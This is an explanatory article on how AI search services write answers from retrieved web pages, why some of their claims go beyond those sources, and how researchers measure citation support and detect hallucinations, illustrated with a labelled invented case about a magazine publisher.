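# Claims that AI search answers add to their sources, and who is responsible for them

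## How a search service writes an answer from web pages

An AI search service answers a question in prose with links to web pages, whereas older search engines returned only a ranked list of pages. Examples include Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, Perplexity and ChatGPT search. The prose comes from a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text with likely words. The pages come from a search index. The operator, the company that offers the service to the public, combines the two. The answer is new text, and a sentence in it may quote a page, paraphrase it, merge it with another page or state something that no page contains.

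Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over 1 billion. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* that in November 2026 Google made a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the default in AI Mode and began using it for the hardest AI Overview questions.

LG Berlin II (2026), a German regional court's judgment in a trademark dispute over imitation perfumes, describes in its factual part what users see in AI Overviews and AI Mode. An AI Overview appears ahead of the ordinary search results. It is an automatically generated summary with links in the text, and a box beside it (below it on a phone) shows the reference pages with links, short extracts and sometimes a thumbnail. AI Mode has its own tab, where users put questions directly to the AI and can ask follow-ups.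 Its answers are based on pages that the search engine has identified as relevant, and its links and box look much like those of an AI Overview.

### Where the method came from

Engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A system fetches documents and gives them to a language model before it writes its answer. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the name in a 2020 paper that joined a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia. Without retrieval, a language model has only its model memory, which is what it learned in training and holds in its parameters. That memory covers nothing after a certain date, and the reader has no source to check.

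Retrieval was expected to help with both problems. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that relevant references make the text more factually accurate and let users trace an answer back to its sources. It also lists new errors that retrieval introduces. A retriever can return an outdated or irrelevant page, which the model then uses in its answer.

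Zhao and colleagues describe the pipeline as a chain of functions. The user's query *q* becomes a refined query *q′*. A retriever returns a set of references *R′*, and a filter keeps the most relevant of them, *R*<sub>final</sub> ⊆ *R′*. The next step combines *q′* and *R*<sub>final</sub> into a prompt *P*, the full text that the model receives. The model *M* writes a response, and a correction step may then compare that response with the references and adjust it. The pipeline can be shortened to *A* = *M*(*q*, *R′*), where *A* is the answer. The answer therefore depends on the model as well as the pages, and the formula does not limit *A* to what *R′* contains.

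The most detailed public account of Google's own system is a patent, *Generative summaries for search results*. Google filed it in March 2023 and obtained it that September, according to Search Engine Roundtable, which reported a belief that it was behind the Search Generative Experience, the trial version of what became AI Overviews. Schwartz (2023) cautioned that holding the patent does not mean Google uses it in Search as described. Nearly every step in the patent is also optional, so it is best read as a record of what Google's engineers thought workable in 2023. Google's later statements describe some of what has changed since.

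An invented case makes the steps easier to follow. Someone types "Is Alder Press a scam?" Alder Press publishes magazines. Two pages on the web look relevant:

- Page A is a review site where two customers report that their magazines came late.
- Page B is a law firm's warning about Alder Register, an unrelated firm that bills businesses for directory entries after phone calls.

### From one question to several searches

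The system rarely searches for the user's words alone. The model generates a set of related queries and runs them at the same time, which Google calls "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. A question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds may set off searches for the best herbicides for lawns, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. Search Engine Journal reported that Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, said on a company podcast that both AI Overviews and AI Mode do this. The newest model extends the practice. Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, promised "a broader range of helpful links than before", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026).

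In the 2023 patent, this step was more restricted. The system can limit its use of related queries to cases where the first results are poor or too similar and the two queries are closely enough connected. One measure of that connection is how often the same device or account has sent both queries within a short time. The system can also use pages that answer the user's recent searches, or queries that it generates from the user's profile or situation without being asked.

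Additional searches find more material, but they also bring in pages about a different question. For the Alder Press query, the additional searches might be "Alder Press reviews", "Alder Press complaints" and "Alder billing scam". Page A is a good result for the first two. Page B closely matches the last one but has little to do with the user's question.

### Choosing pages and cutting them down

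Each search yields a ranked list, and the system takes pages from the top, between two and five in the patent's examples. Some of the ranking measures depend on the query, such as a page's position in the results, how often users select it, its language and its distance from the user. Others depend only on the page, such as its popularity, its freshness, and a trustworthiness score that may be based on the author, the domain and the links pointing to it. A third group depends on the user's profile and recent activity. Two people who type "history of Louisville", one in Kentucky and one in Louisville, Colorado, can get different pages and so different summaries. None of the listed measures directly tests whether a page is about the firm or person the user had in mind, so a law firm's site could score well on trustworthiness but be about a different Alder.

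Web pages are often too long to use whole, so the system cuts them into passages. In the patent, the system can choose a passage because it shares words with the query or because the two have similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a smaller model, called an encoder, computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system may also include captions of a page's images. If the material is still too long for the answering model, another model can summarise it first, and the answer then summarises those summaries.

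Google sells businesses a related tool for searching their own documents. According to Google Cloud's *Get search summaries (Legacy)*, when a customer turns on "chunk mode", the tool writes summaries from chunks of documents and cites those chunks. For its public search engine, Google tells site owners that they don't need to break up their pages because its systems can find the relevant part of a longer text.

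Cutting a page into extracts saves space but removes context. An extract from Page B might include the sentence about phone calls and bills but leave out the line that gives the firm's full name.

### The prompt and the writing

The system now assembles the prompt. It can start with an instruction, such as the patent's example, "summarize the following content", followed by the passages. A model trained specifically to summarise may not need an instruction. The prompt usually includes the user's question as well, though the patent also covers a version in which the model processes the pages without it. The system can add a short label before or after each passage to identify the source page.

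The model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position *t*, it uses the prompt *P* and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, *p*(*w*<sub>t</sub> | *P*, *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>t−1</sub>). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Page B's passage in the prompt makes words such as "directory" and "bills" far more likely. Training also shapes the probabilities, because it sets the parameters that turn the prompt into numbers. This basic loop has no separate step that checks whether a sentence is true or which page supports it. LG Berlin II gave much the same account, saying that the AI uses patterns from its training data to produce word sequences that probably fit the query, while following the system's instructions for summarising the retrieved pages.

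Google's engineers knew that a summary could include material that wasn't in its source pages, and they present this as an advantage in the patent. The summary may quote or paraphrase the pages, but it may also include content "not directly (or even indirectly) derivable" from them. The model produces this content from its "world knowledge", the patent's term for model memory, although the pages still influence it by steering the model towards a subject.

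Two years later, in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google described the product differently. It said it had designed AI Overviews to show only information that high-quality web results support, and that they therefore generally do not "hallucinate" (present unsupported content as fact) in the way other language-model products might. Google was more guarded about AI Mode, then an experiment, and said the feature might in rare cases confidently present inaccurate information. To address this, it described using a reward in training for statements that are likely to be accurate and that the inputs support.

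The patent and the 2025 document are compatible, because the patent covers what a system may do and the 2025 document states a design goal. A training reward makes supported sentences more frequent but does not prevent unsupported ones.

### Two ways of attaching links

A link beside a sentence can come about in two quite different ways, and the patent covers both.

The model can add citations as it writes. Each passage in the prompt has a label, and the model can put that label next to the words that draw on the passage. The software then turns the label into a link. The model predicts the label the same way it predicts the rest of the sentence, so the label can be wrong for the same reasons.

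Alternatively, a separate program adds links once the text is finished. The patent sets out the procedure:

1. The program takes a portion of the answer, for instance one sentence.
2. It picks a candidate page. This may be one of the pages that went into the prompt, or a page that the program finds by running a new search on the sentence.
3. An encoder computes embeddings for the sentence and for a part of the page, and the program measures the distance between them.
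4. If the distance is below a set threshold, the program counts the page as verifying the sentence and attaches a link, sometimes to the exact passage.
5. If not, it can try further candidates up to a limit, and then moves on to the next sentence.

A short distance shows that two texts are similar in meaning, but not that one supports the other. The new search in the second step can also produce an after-the-fact citation, a link to a page that had no influence on the sentence. In one version, the model writes the entire answer from the query, with no pages in the prompt, and the service adds every link afterwards. A reader cannot tell such a link from one to a page that the model used.

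Under this procedure, a sentence stays in the answer without a link if no page passes the test for it. The patent describes a separate safeguard, a confidence score for each portion of the summary or for the whole. The score can be based on the model's confidence and on the number and trustworthiness of the pages that verify the text. The system could then colour portions green, orange or red, or withhold a summary that scores too low. In its 2025 document, Google said that AI Overviews are meant to appear only where it has high confidence in the quality of the response, which is close to withholding low-scoring summaries.

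Google has not made clear which way of linking its current products use, and the patent allows a system to combine them. In its guide for website owners, Google promises links to pages "that support the information in the response" but does not specify how the links are produced. In October 2026, the company announced clearer links and more context about sources in both products (Budaraju, 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*).

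### The finished answer

Suppose the service answers the question about Alder Press with four claims. A claim is the smallest part of an answer that can be true or false by itself.

1. Alder Press is known for dubious practices. (No link.)
2. Customers report late deliveries. (Linked to Page A.)
3. It bills businesses for directory entries after phone calls. (Linked to Page B.)
4. It was fined in 2023. (No link.)

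The third claim closely follows the wording of Page B, so either way of linking could have connected it to that page, even though the page is about Alder Register. The four claims appear on the screen as one paragraph, all in the same tone.

Two people who ask the same question may get different answers. LG Berlin II recorded that both of Google's functions generate new text for every query, so the answers are not reliably repeatable. Answers can vary because the index changes, the ranking can depend on place and user, and the software may pick a different token where several are likely. They can also vary with the wording of the question, and Google gave the example of one user who asks why an iguana is a good pet and another who asks why it isn't. The patent also covers replacing the summary with a revised one during a single visit, after the user opens a result. If Alder Press hears of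 the supposed fine from a customer and types in the same question, the fourth claim may be missing. Unless the customer took a screenshot, the company would then depend on the operator's records to show what the answer had been.

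## What it means for a claim to go beyond its sources

Of the four claims in the Alder Press answer, only the one about late deliveries matches what a page reports about that company. The third claim looks equally well sourced but isn't. Sorting such cases consistently requires a test. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google Research, describes a widely used one called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS.

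### The "according to" test

We can test a sentence *s* from the answer against *P*, the text that the system offers as its source, by joining them as "According to *P*, *s*". The sentence passes if a "generic hearer", an idealised ordinary listener, would affirm the joined statement with a chosen level of confidence.

Many sentences need rewriting first. If someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, a system may reply "he was 25 years old". No page can support that until it is clear who "he" is and which date is meant. Rashkin and colleagues therefore test a stand-alone version with the same meaning, called an explicature: "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." They also fix a time *t*, because a statement such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" only becomes true on a certain date. With *c* for the context and *E*(*c*,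 *s*) for the stand-alone version, their full definition has four conditions:

1. The system supplies *P*, one or more parts of some body of text, along with *s*.
2. A reader can tell what *s* means in context *c*.
3. *E*(*c*, *s*) is a statement, not a question or a command.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *E*(*c*, *s*)", read as of time *t*.

Rewriting the third Alder Press claim to stand alone shows that it goes beyond its source. The stand-alone version is "Alder Press bills businesses for directory entries after phone calls". Nobody who had read all of Page B would attribute that claim to the page, because the page is about Alder Register.

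The test is strict about details. Under the instructions for human raters, "the subway was first opened in late 1904" fails if the page gives only the year. A sentence also fails if it is misleadingly worded or leaves out important context. But the test doesn't cover where a sentence came from, so a sentence that a model writes from memory passes if the service then attaches a page that supports it.

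### Support and truth

Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy. A claim can therefore be false even though its source supports it, or true even though its source doesn't. Three of the examples below come from their paper. The one about hair comes from a web passage that Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*.

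| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The New York subway opened in 1904. (The source gives that year.) | Hair grows faster if you cut it at a new moon. (The source gives this advice.) |
| **Not supported** | "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from a 1945 musical. (The source names the musical but gives no year.) | Michael Jordan won the All-Star Game's most valuable player award four times. (The source has three.) |

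Researchers often measure whether sources support a claim because its truth is harder to judge. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, point out that a reader with a link can check what a page contains and then decide whether to believe it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, give another reason. If a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority email support, the answer should come from the current policy document, because a model may remember a correct answer about a different plan or an earlier year.

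When a supported claim is false, the mistake is already on the source page, and the person it harms can ask the page's author to correct it. There may be no such page if the claim is unsupported. The claim that Alder Press was fined belongs in the bottom row of the table whether or not it is true, and a reader can't tell from the answer whether it is.

### Three readings of "in no source"

The phrase "in no source" can mean three different things, and each takes different evidence to establish.

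A claim can be said to go beyond its sources when the cited page doesn't support it. Any reader can check this by opening the link. The fault may be minor, since the system may have taken the claim from one page and linked to another.

A claim also goes beyond its sources if none of the retrieved pages supports it. Yu and colleagues judge answers this way, counting only the retrieved text as evidence. An outsider usually can't make this check, because a system may retrieve pages that it doesn't cite, and only the operator's records would list them.

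Finally, it can mean that the claim appears nowhere on the web. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this for summaries of single documents. When a document didn't support a sentence, annotators searched Bing and had to link to a reliable page if they found confirmation. A sentence is "out-dependent" if the document doesn't imply it alone but does together with outside knowledge. It is "fabricated" if the document doesn't contradict it but doesn't imply it even with outside knowledge. About 9% of the sentences were out-dependent, enough to change a system's score noticeably depending on which reading the evaluator picks. Absence from the whole web is also the hardest reading to prove, because a search that finds nothing may have missed the page.

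A local newspaper may have reported a fine against Alder Press in 2023. If the system retrieved the article but left out the link, the fourth claim has a source that the reader can't see. If the system never retrieved the article, the claim goes beyond its sources, even though the newspaper had published it. If no such article exists, the accusation may have first appeared in the operator's answer. Alder Press could dispute the accusation with the newspaper in the first two cases, but only with the operator in the third.

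### Paraphrase, inference, synthesis and addition

An answer may use different words from its sources and still be supported. Yu and colleagues illustrate the range with invented terms for a free trial. The trial lasts 14 days, and only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension. Only new users who verify their identity are eligible, and they may request one extension of seven days.

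"The free trial lasts 14 days" is a paraphrase, or in this case a repetition. The answer's claim that new users who have verified their identity can extend the trial once, by seven days, is a synthesis, because it follows from three sentences of the terms together but from none of them alone. It would be just as well supported if those sentences were on three different pages. In the worked example, a check of the full text finds support for this claim, but a check of two neighbouring sentences at a time does not. "The trial includes priority email support" is an addition, because nothing in the terms mentions support.

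The same answer also tells users that they needn't verify their identity, which contradicts the terms. Zhao and colleagues treat contradictions and unverifiable statements as separate types of hallucination. Both lack support, but a contradiction is easier to demonstrate because one sentence from the source is enough. Showing that a claim was added requires checking everything the system retrieved.

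A valid inference states something new that must be true if the source is true. Ding and colleagues give the example of a news text reporting that Eugene, Oregon, received the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, as Osaka had for 2007. A summary added that this was not the first time bidding had been skipped. The text doesn't say so directly, but the conclusion follows from the facts it gives. They call such a sentence implicitly supported. A sentence is explicitly supported only if every event, relation or state in it also has an equivalent in the document.

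### Hard cases

Claims that rely on common knowledge are the hardest to classify. One of Ding and colleagues' documents reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The annotators labelled the summary's claim out-dependent because the document doesn't say that the Masters winner receives a green jacket, though a golf fan would know it. Liu and colleagues are stricter and want a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) are more lenient. They label some sentences "Supplementary" rather than "Supported", but count both kinds as faithful.

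Ding and colleagues' dividing line seems the most workable. Readers may use their knowledge of the language, but any knowledge of the world has to come from the source page. By that rule, the Masters claim goes beyond its source, though it is harmless.

A calculated figure stays within its source if the source contains all the numbers used and the calculation needs no other information. For example, if a source gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968, an answer can state that he was 25 when it came out. Rashkin and colleagues also give a less clear example. A source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the answer gives 558 minutes for the whole "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. The addition is correct, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three running times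 are for the cinema versions, which the source specifies only for the first.

A source supports an evaluation only if it makes the same evaluation. Rashkin and colleagues reject the statement that Louis XIV "was a very good person" because it is an opinion and the source only describes how he enlarged Versailles. "Alder Press is known for dubious practices" contains both an opinion (the practices are dubious) and a factual claim (many people think so). Page A describes two customers whose magazines came late. Two complaints about lateness don't establish dishonesty or a reputation for it, so the page supports neither part of the claim. The page would support "Two customers complained of late deliveries."

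A conclusion can also rest on premises from different pages. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence crediting cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, where one page supports the first benefit and another supports the second. Together, the two pages fully support the sentence. But if a conclusion depends on a connection between the pages, that connection needs a source too. If one page names J. Meyer as a firm's director and another reports a J. Meyer's conviction for fraud, "the firm's director has a fraud conviction" is an addition unless a source also shows that they are the same person.

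Hu and colleagues reproduce an answer about sesame seeds that shows several of these difficulties. It comes from *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked the unsupported parts. The model was asked how to use sesame seeds and told to rely strictly on three passages. Passage 1 mentions that you can make your own sesame milk, and Passage 2 explains how to toast the seeds in a pan. The answer recommended making sesame milk by grinding the seeds to a powder and adding water or another liquid, and it cited Passage 2 for this.

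This sentence contains two claims. Passage 1 supports the first, that you can make sesame milk, so only the citation is wrong. The second, the method, goes beyond the sources because it is in none of the three passages. The annotator marked it for that reason, while conceding that it "might be correct". Ding and colleagues would probably call it out-dependent, since a web search should turn up a recipe. The addition is harmless, but a model might add a fine to a company's history in the same way, by supplying a detail about a subject the source mentioned.

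### Where annotators disagree

Rashkin and colleagues had five trained raters judge each example. Across four datasets, pairs of raters agreed 88% to 92% of the time on whether the source supported the text. Two of the authors then judged a small sample as experts, and the raters agreed with them less often, 86% of the time for news summaries and 78% for answers to questions. The experts tended to be stricter. Most of the disputes over answers to questions were about names. In one example, three of the five raters rejected an answer about Ann Veneman, a former US agriculture secretary, because the source passage called her only "she" and "Veneman".

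Such strictness matters for the third Alder Press claim. If a rater sees only an extract from Page B that leaves out the firm's full name, and reads it leniently, they will assume it refers to Alder Press and pass the claim. The same rater would reject the claim after seeing the whole page. Rashkin and colleagues let users of their test decide how strict to be. For accusations against a named person or company, it is better to be strict about names.

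People also agree less about which words are at fault than about whether an answer has a fault. In *RAGTruth*, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole answers but on 78.8% of the marked passages. Yu and colleagues report that when other researchers rechecked 408 of the answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Different standards may explain part of the increase, but the original annotators also missed many unsupported details, which are easy to overlook. The sesame answer, for instance, recommends the seeds for breads and muffins and cites Passage 1, which doesn't mention baking, but the annotator's note, as Hu and colleagues quote it, covers only the milk.

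Some disagreements have no right answer because the sentence has two meanings. One summary in Ding and colleagues' data describes a factory that "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this sentence if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) proposes filtering out such cases before scoring, so that evaluators don't lose marks for choosing either legitimate reading.

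### Citation recall and precision

Once each claim has a verdict, two numbers describe how well an answer's links work:

- Citation recall = claims that their citations support ÷ all claims
- Citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, define recall exactly for their benchmark, ALCE. Let *C*<sub>i</sub> be the set of passages that statement *s*<sub>i</sub> cites. Let *φ*(*C*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>i</sub>) be 1 if those passages, read together, imply the statement, and 0 otherwise. ALCE uses a program to compute *φ*, but a person can judge it with the "according to" test. The recall of a statement is 1 if it has at least one citation and *φ*(*C*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>i</sub>) = 1, and 0 otherwise. The recall of the answer is the average over its statements.

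For precision, a citation *c* is "irrelevant" if it doesn't support the statement alone, *φ*(*c*, *s*<sub>i</sub>) = 0, and the remaining citations support it without *c*, *φ*(*C*<sub>i</sub> \ {*c*}, *s*<sub>i</sub>) = 1. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. In the cycling example, both citations score 1 because removing either one leaves half the sentence without support. Two pages that each support the whole sentence also both score 1. The rule allows this because careful writers often cite more than they strictly need. The recall condition is needed because, if the citations together don't support the statement, even a useless citation wouldn't meet the definition of irrelevant.

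For the Alder Press answer the calculation is short:

| Claim | Citation | Recall of the claim | Precision of the citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known for dubious practices | None | 0 | – |
| Late deliveries | Page A | 1 | 1 |
| Bills businesses after phone calls | Page B | 0 | 0 |
| Fined in 2023 | None | 0 | – |
| **Average** | | **1/4 = 25%** | **1/2 = 50%** |

Neither measure is enough on its own. An answer with ten claims and one correct link has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Liu and colleagues note that an answer that cited every page on the internet for every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. They combine the two measures in a harmonic mean, *F*<sub>1</sub> = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 33% for Alder Press.

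The result also depends on how one divides the text. Gao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both score whole sentences, and the latter explain that linguistics has no clear definition of a claim. Suppose the service had written the same four claims as two sentences, with the dubious practices and the late deliveries in one, and the phone calls and the fine in the other. Page A would then support only half of its sentence, and ALCE gives no credit for partial support. Recall and precision would both drop to zero, although the answer contained the same information.

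An answer can have low recall even if few of its claims go beyond the sources. Without the link to Page A, the recall of the Alder Press answer would fall from 25% to 0%, but the share of claims beyond the sources would stay at 75%, because Page A would still support the claim about late deliveries. As long as every cited page is among the retrieved ones, the share of claims beyond the sources can't be higher than 100% minus recall, but it can be much lower if a service leaves out many links.

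## How a model's memory fills gaps in the retrieved pages

Neither page in the Alder Press example mentions a fine. The model can still write "It was fined in 2023", because its parameters affect the probability of every word. An instruction to use only the supplied pages is just more text in the prompt, so it can make such a sentence less likely but can't prevent it.

### Two routes to the next word

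Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and each layer adds two updates to it:

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x*<sub>old</sub> + *a* + *f*

The update *a* comes from the layer's attention heads and *f* from its feed-forward part. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

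Attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another. A head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then passes on information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Some heads mainly copy, so if one of them puts a high weight on "late" in Page A, the model becomes more likely to write "late" next.

The feed-forward part works on one position at a time and has no direct access to the pages. Researchers often describe it as a store of learned associations, each with a key and a value:

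*f* = *m*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + …

Each value *v*<sub>i</sub> is a list of numbers that favours certain words, and *m*<sub>i</sub> depends on how closely the hidden state matches the corresponding key. Training fixes the keys and values, so they don't change with the pages the system retrieves. Suppose many training texts about disreputable firms went on to mention fines. A hidden state that represents "a firm with dubious practices" may then match keys whose values favour "fined", even if no training text mentioned Alder Press.

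Both updates go into the same sum, so a detail from memory reads just like one from a page.

### Measuring the two routes in ReDeEP

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the two contributions separately. They concentrated on cases where the retrieved text was accurate and relevant, so they mainly studied why models depart from good pages. For the first analysis they used Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model with seven billion parameters, and the training part of *RAGTruth*, the annotated collection that includes the sesame answer.

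Their external context score estimates how far an answer reflects the document text that a head attends to. For each answer token, they take the 10% of document tokens with the highest attention weights and average the final hidden states of those tokens. They then compare that average, *e*, with the answer token's own final hidden state, *x*:

*E* = (*e* · *x*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*x*‖)

This is a cosine similarity, which equals 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

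The parametric knowledge score estimates how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction. Sun and colleagues convert the hidden states just before and just after the layer into next-word probabilities, *q*<sub>before</sub> and *q*<sub>after</sub>, and measure how far apart they are:

*P* = JSD(*q*<sub>before</sub> ‖ *q*<sub>after</sub>)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and is larger the more they differ. Averaging each score over all the tokens gives a score for the whole answer.

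Faithful answers had a higher average context score than hallucinated ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, although the correlation was moderate (0.41). Hallucinated answers had a higher knowledge score in the later layers.

A follow-up test suggests that in hallucinated answers, the copying heads had usually attended to the right part of the document and the information got lost later. Sun and colleagues took hallucinated answers and found the document passage that received the most attention when the model wrote the faulty words. They then used GPT-4o, a commercial model, to judge whether that passage was enough to expose the fault. It was in 77.5% of cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that other heads may suppress the information the copying heads bring in.

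They also replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. As controls, they did the same to neighbouring heads and layers. Both interventions changed the probability of faithful answers much more than the controls did, which shows that these components matter for faithful answers. The experiment is weaker evidence about how hallucinations normally arise, since a tenfold increase is far outside the model's ordinary operation.

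A second intervention comes closer to answering that question. Whenever a running score based on *E* and *P* passed a threshold, the software strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers, for instance by factors of 5 and 0.2. Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, using the *RAGTruth* and Dolly datasets. In GPT-4o's pairwise comparisons of the answers, the adjustment appeared to reduce hallucinations "to a certain extent".

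The combined score detected hallucinated answers in *RAGTruth* with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the model and on whether the score was computed by token or by longer chunk. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing would give 0.5. Together, the two scores therefore detect these models' hallucinations better than chance, but they still misclassify many answers.

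### Memory also helps a model use its pages

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, found a larger contribution from memory when models cited correctly than when they cited wrongly, which doesn't fit the idea that less memory means fewer hallucinations. They had Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters write long reports from up to 15 documents, and examined the hidden states at the moment each model wrote a citation number. They measured memory by the size of the feed-forward update, ‖*f*‖, and interpret the larger updates for correct citations as a sign that the model's stored knowledge corroborates what the document contains.

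The two results can both be true. Sun and colleagues averaged over all the words of an answer, whereas Dassen and colleagues looked only at citation numbers, and a wrong citation can appear next to a correct fact. The newer study is also small, with 93 wrong citations from one model and 107 from the other. Dassen and colleagues also criticise the older scores. They say that converting intermediate hidden states into word probabilities is unreliable, which would affect *P*, and that *E* mixes the instructions and the question in with the documents, though the published formula covers only the retrieved text.

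A model needs its memory even to paraphrase. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, gave a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, a passage stating that mosquitoes have "a pair of wings" and asked how many wings a mosquito has. It answered "two". The passage never uses that word, so the model had to draw the meaning of "pair" from its memory. In the last layers, the probability of "two" rose after the feed-forward updates. This answer is fully supported by the test in the previous section, even though a feed-forward layer that turns "pair" into "two" performs the same kind of operation as one that turns "dubious practices" into "fined".

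The words a model has already written also influence the rest of its answer. Hu and colleagues traced each part of an answer back to the text that had contributed to it, using Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Hallucinated parts depended more on what the model had already written and less on the supplied documents. The researchers suggest that the model produces these parts the way it produces linking words, which mostly have to fit the sentence so far. This would be consistent with the Alder Press answer, where a fine is a natural continuation once the model has written that the firm is known for dubious practices.

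If that is right, answers that stay close to the wording of their pages should contain fewer additions. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reports that, for six models on the 839 questions in *RAGTruth*'s question-answering part, answers that copied more tended to have a lower density of hallucinations. This is only a correlation, and easy questions may lead to both more copying and fewer errors.

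### Taking a passage away

Another way to find out where a claim came from is to remove a passage and see whether the model would still write the same words. Li and colleagues keep the answer fixed, delete one sentence *c*<sub>i</sub> from the retrieved text *C*, and recompute the probabilities at every position in the answer. With *Q* for the question and *r*<sub>j</sub> for the answer's *j*-th token, the influence of the sentence is

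JSD(*c*<sub>i</sub>) = Σ<sub>j</sub> JSD( *p*(*r*<sub>j</sub> | *C*, *Q*) ‖ *p*(*r*<sub>j</sub> | *C* \ {*c*<sub>i</sub>}, *Q*) )

For two distributions *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> with average *M* = ½(*P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub>), the divergence is

JSD(*P*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *P*<sub>2</sub>) = ½ Σ *P*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*P*<sub>1</sub>/*M*) + ½ Σ *P*<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*P*<sub>2</sub>/*M*)

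Each sum runs over all possible next words. With logarithms to base 2, the result lies between 0 and 1 bit for each position.

Here is an invented calculation for two words of the Alder Press answer, with all other possible words lumped together:

| | Probability with the sentence | Probability without it | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "late", after removing Page A's sentence on late magazines | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.278 bits |
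| "fined", after removing the same sentence | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.0004 bits |

For "late", the average *M* is 0.5 for the word and 0.5 for everything else. The first sum is 0.8 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.2/0.5) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278. The second sum is also 0.278, so their average is 0.278. The sentence strongly affects "late" but hardly affects "fined".

If no sentence has much influence on an answer, Li and colleagues conclude that the model answered from memory or that the retrieved passages were irrelevant. They suggest attaching a "low-evidence" flag when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. In the mosquito answer, removing the sentence about wings changed "two" more than any other word.

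Li and colleagues tested the method on four Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, using three sets of questions for which people had marked the sentence containing the answer. It picked the marked sentence about 10.7% more accurately on average than earlier methods. They also used the scores to find influential components in Qwen2-7B, and turned a component down when it pushed the prediction the wrong way. The share of answers that contradicted the truth even though the context contained it fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, compared with 12.7% when they turned down random components. The experiment measured contradictions, so it doesn't show whether the same adjustment would stop a model from adding a fine.

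A page's influence on a claim also doesn't always show whether the page supports it. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, warns that stored knowledge, repeated evidence and a shared topic can all distort the measurement. If two pages both report a fine, removing either one may change little, although both support the claim. Removing a page may also change little if the model would have produced the same fact anyway, and Bouke found the signal weakest on short factual questions for this reason. A page can also strongly influence a claim that it doesn't support. Page B's warning about bills and phone calls could make "fined" much likelier without mentioning a fine, so removing Page B would have a large effect.

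### When the pages lack the answer

A model can abstain, or decline to answer, when its pages lack the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often models abstain. They call the context sufficient if it allows a plausible, definite answer to the question. The answer needn't be true, so a judge can apply the definition without knowing the truth. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

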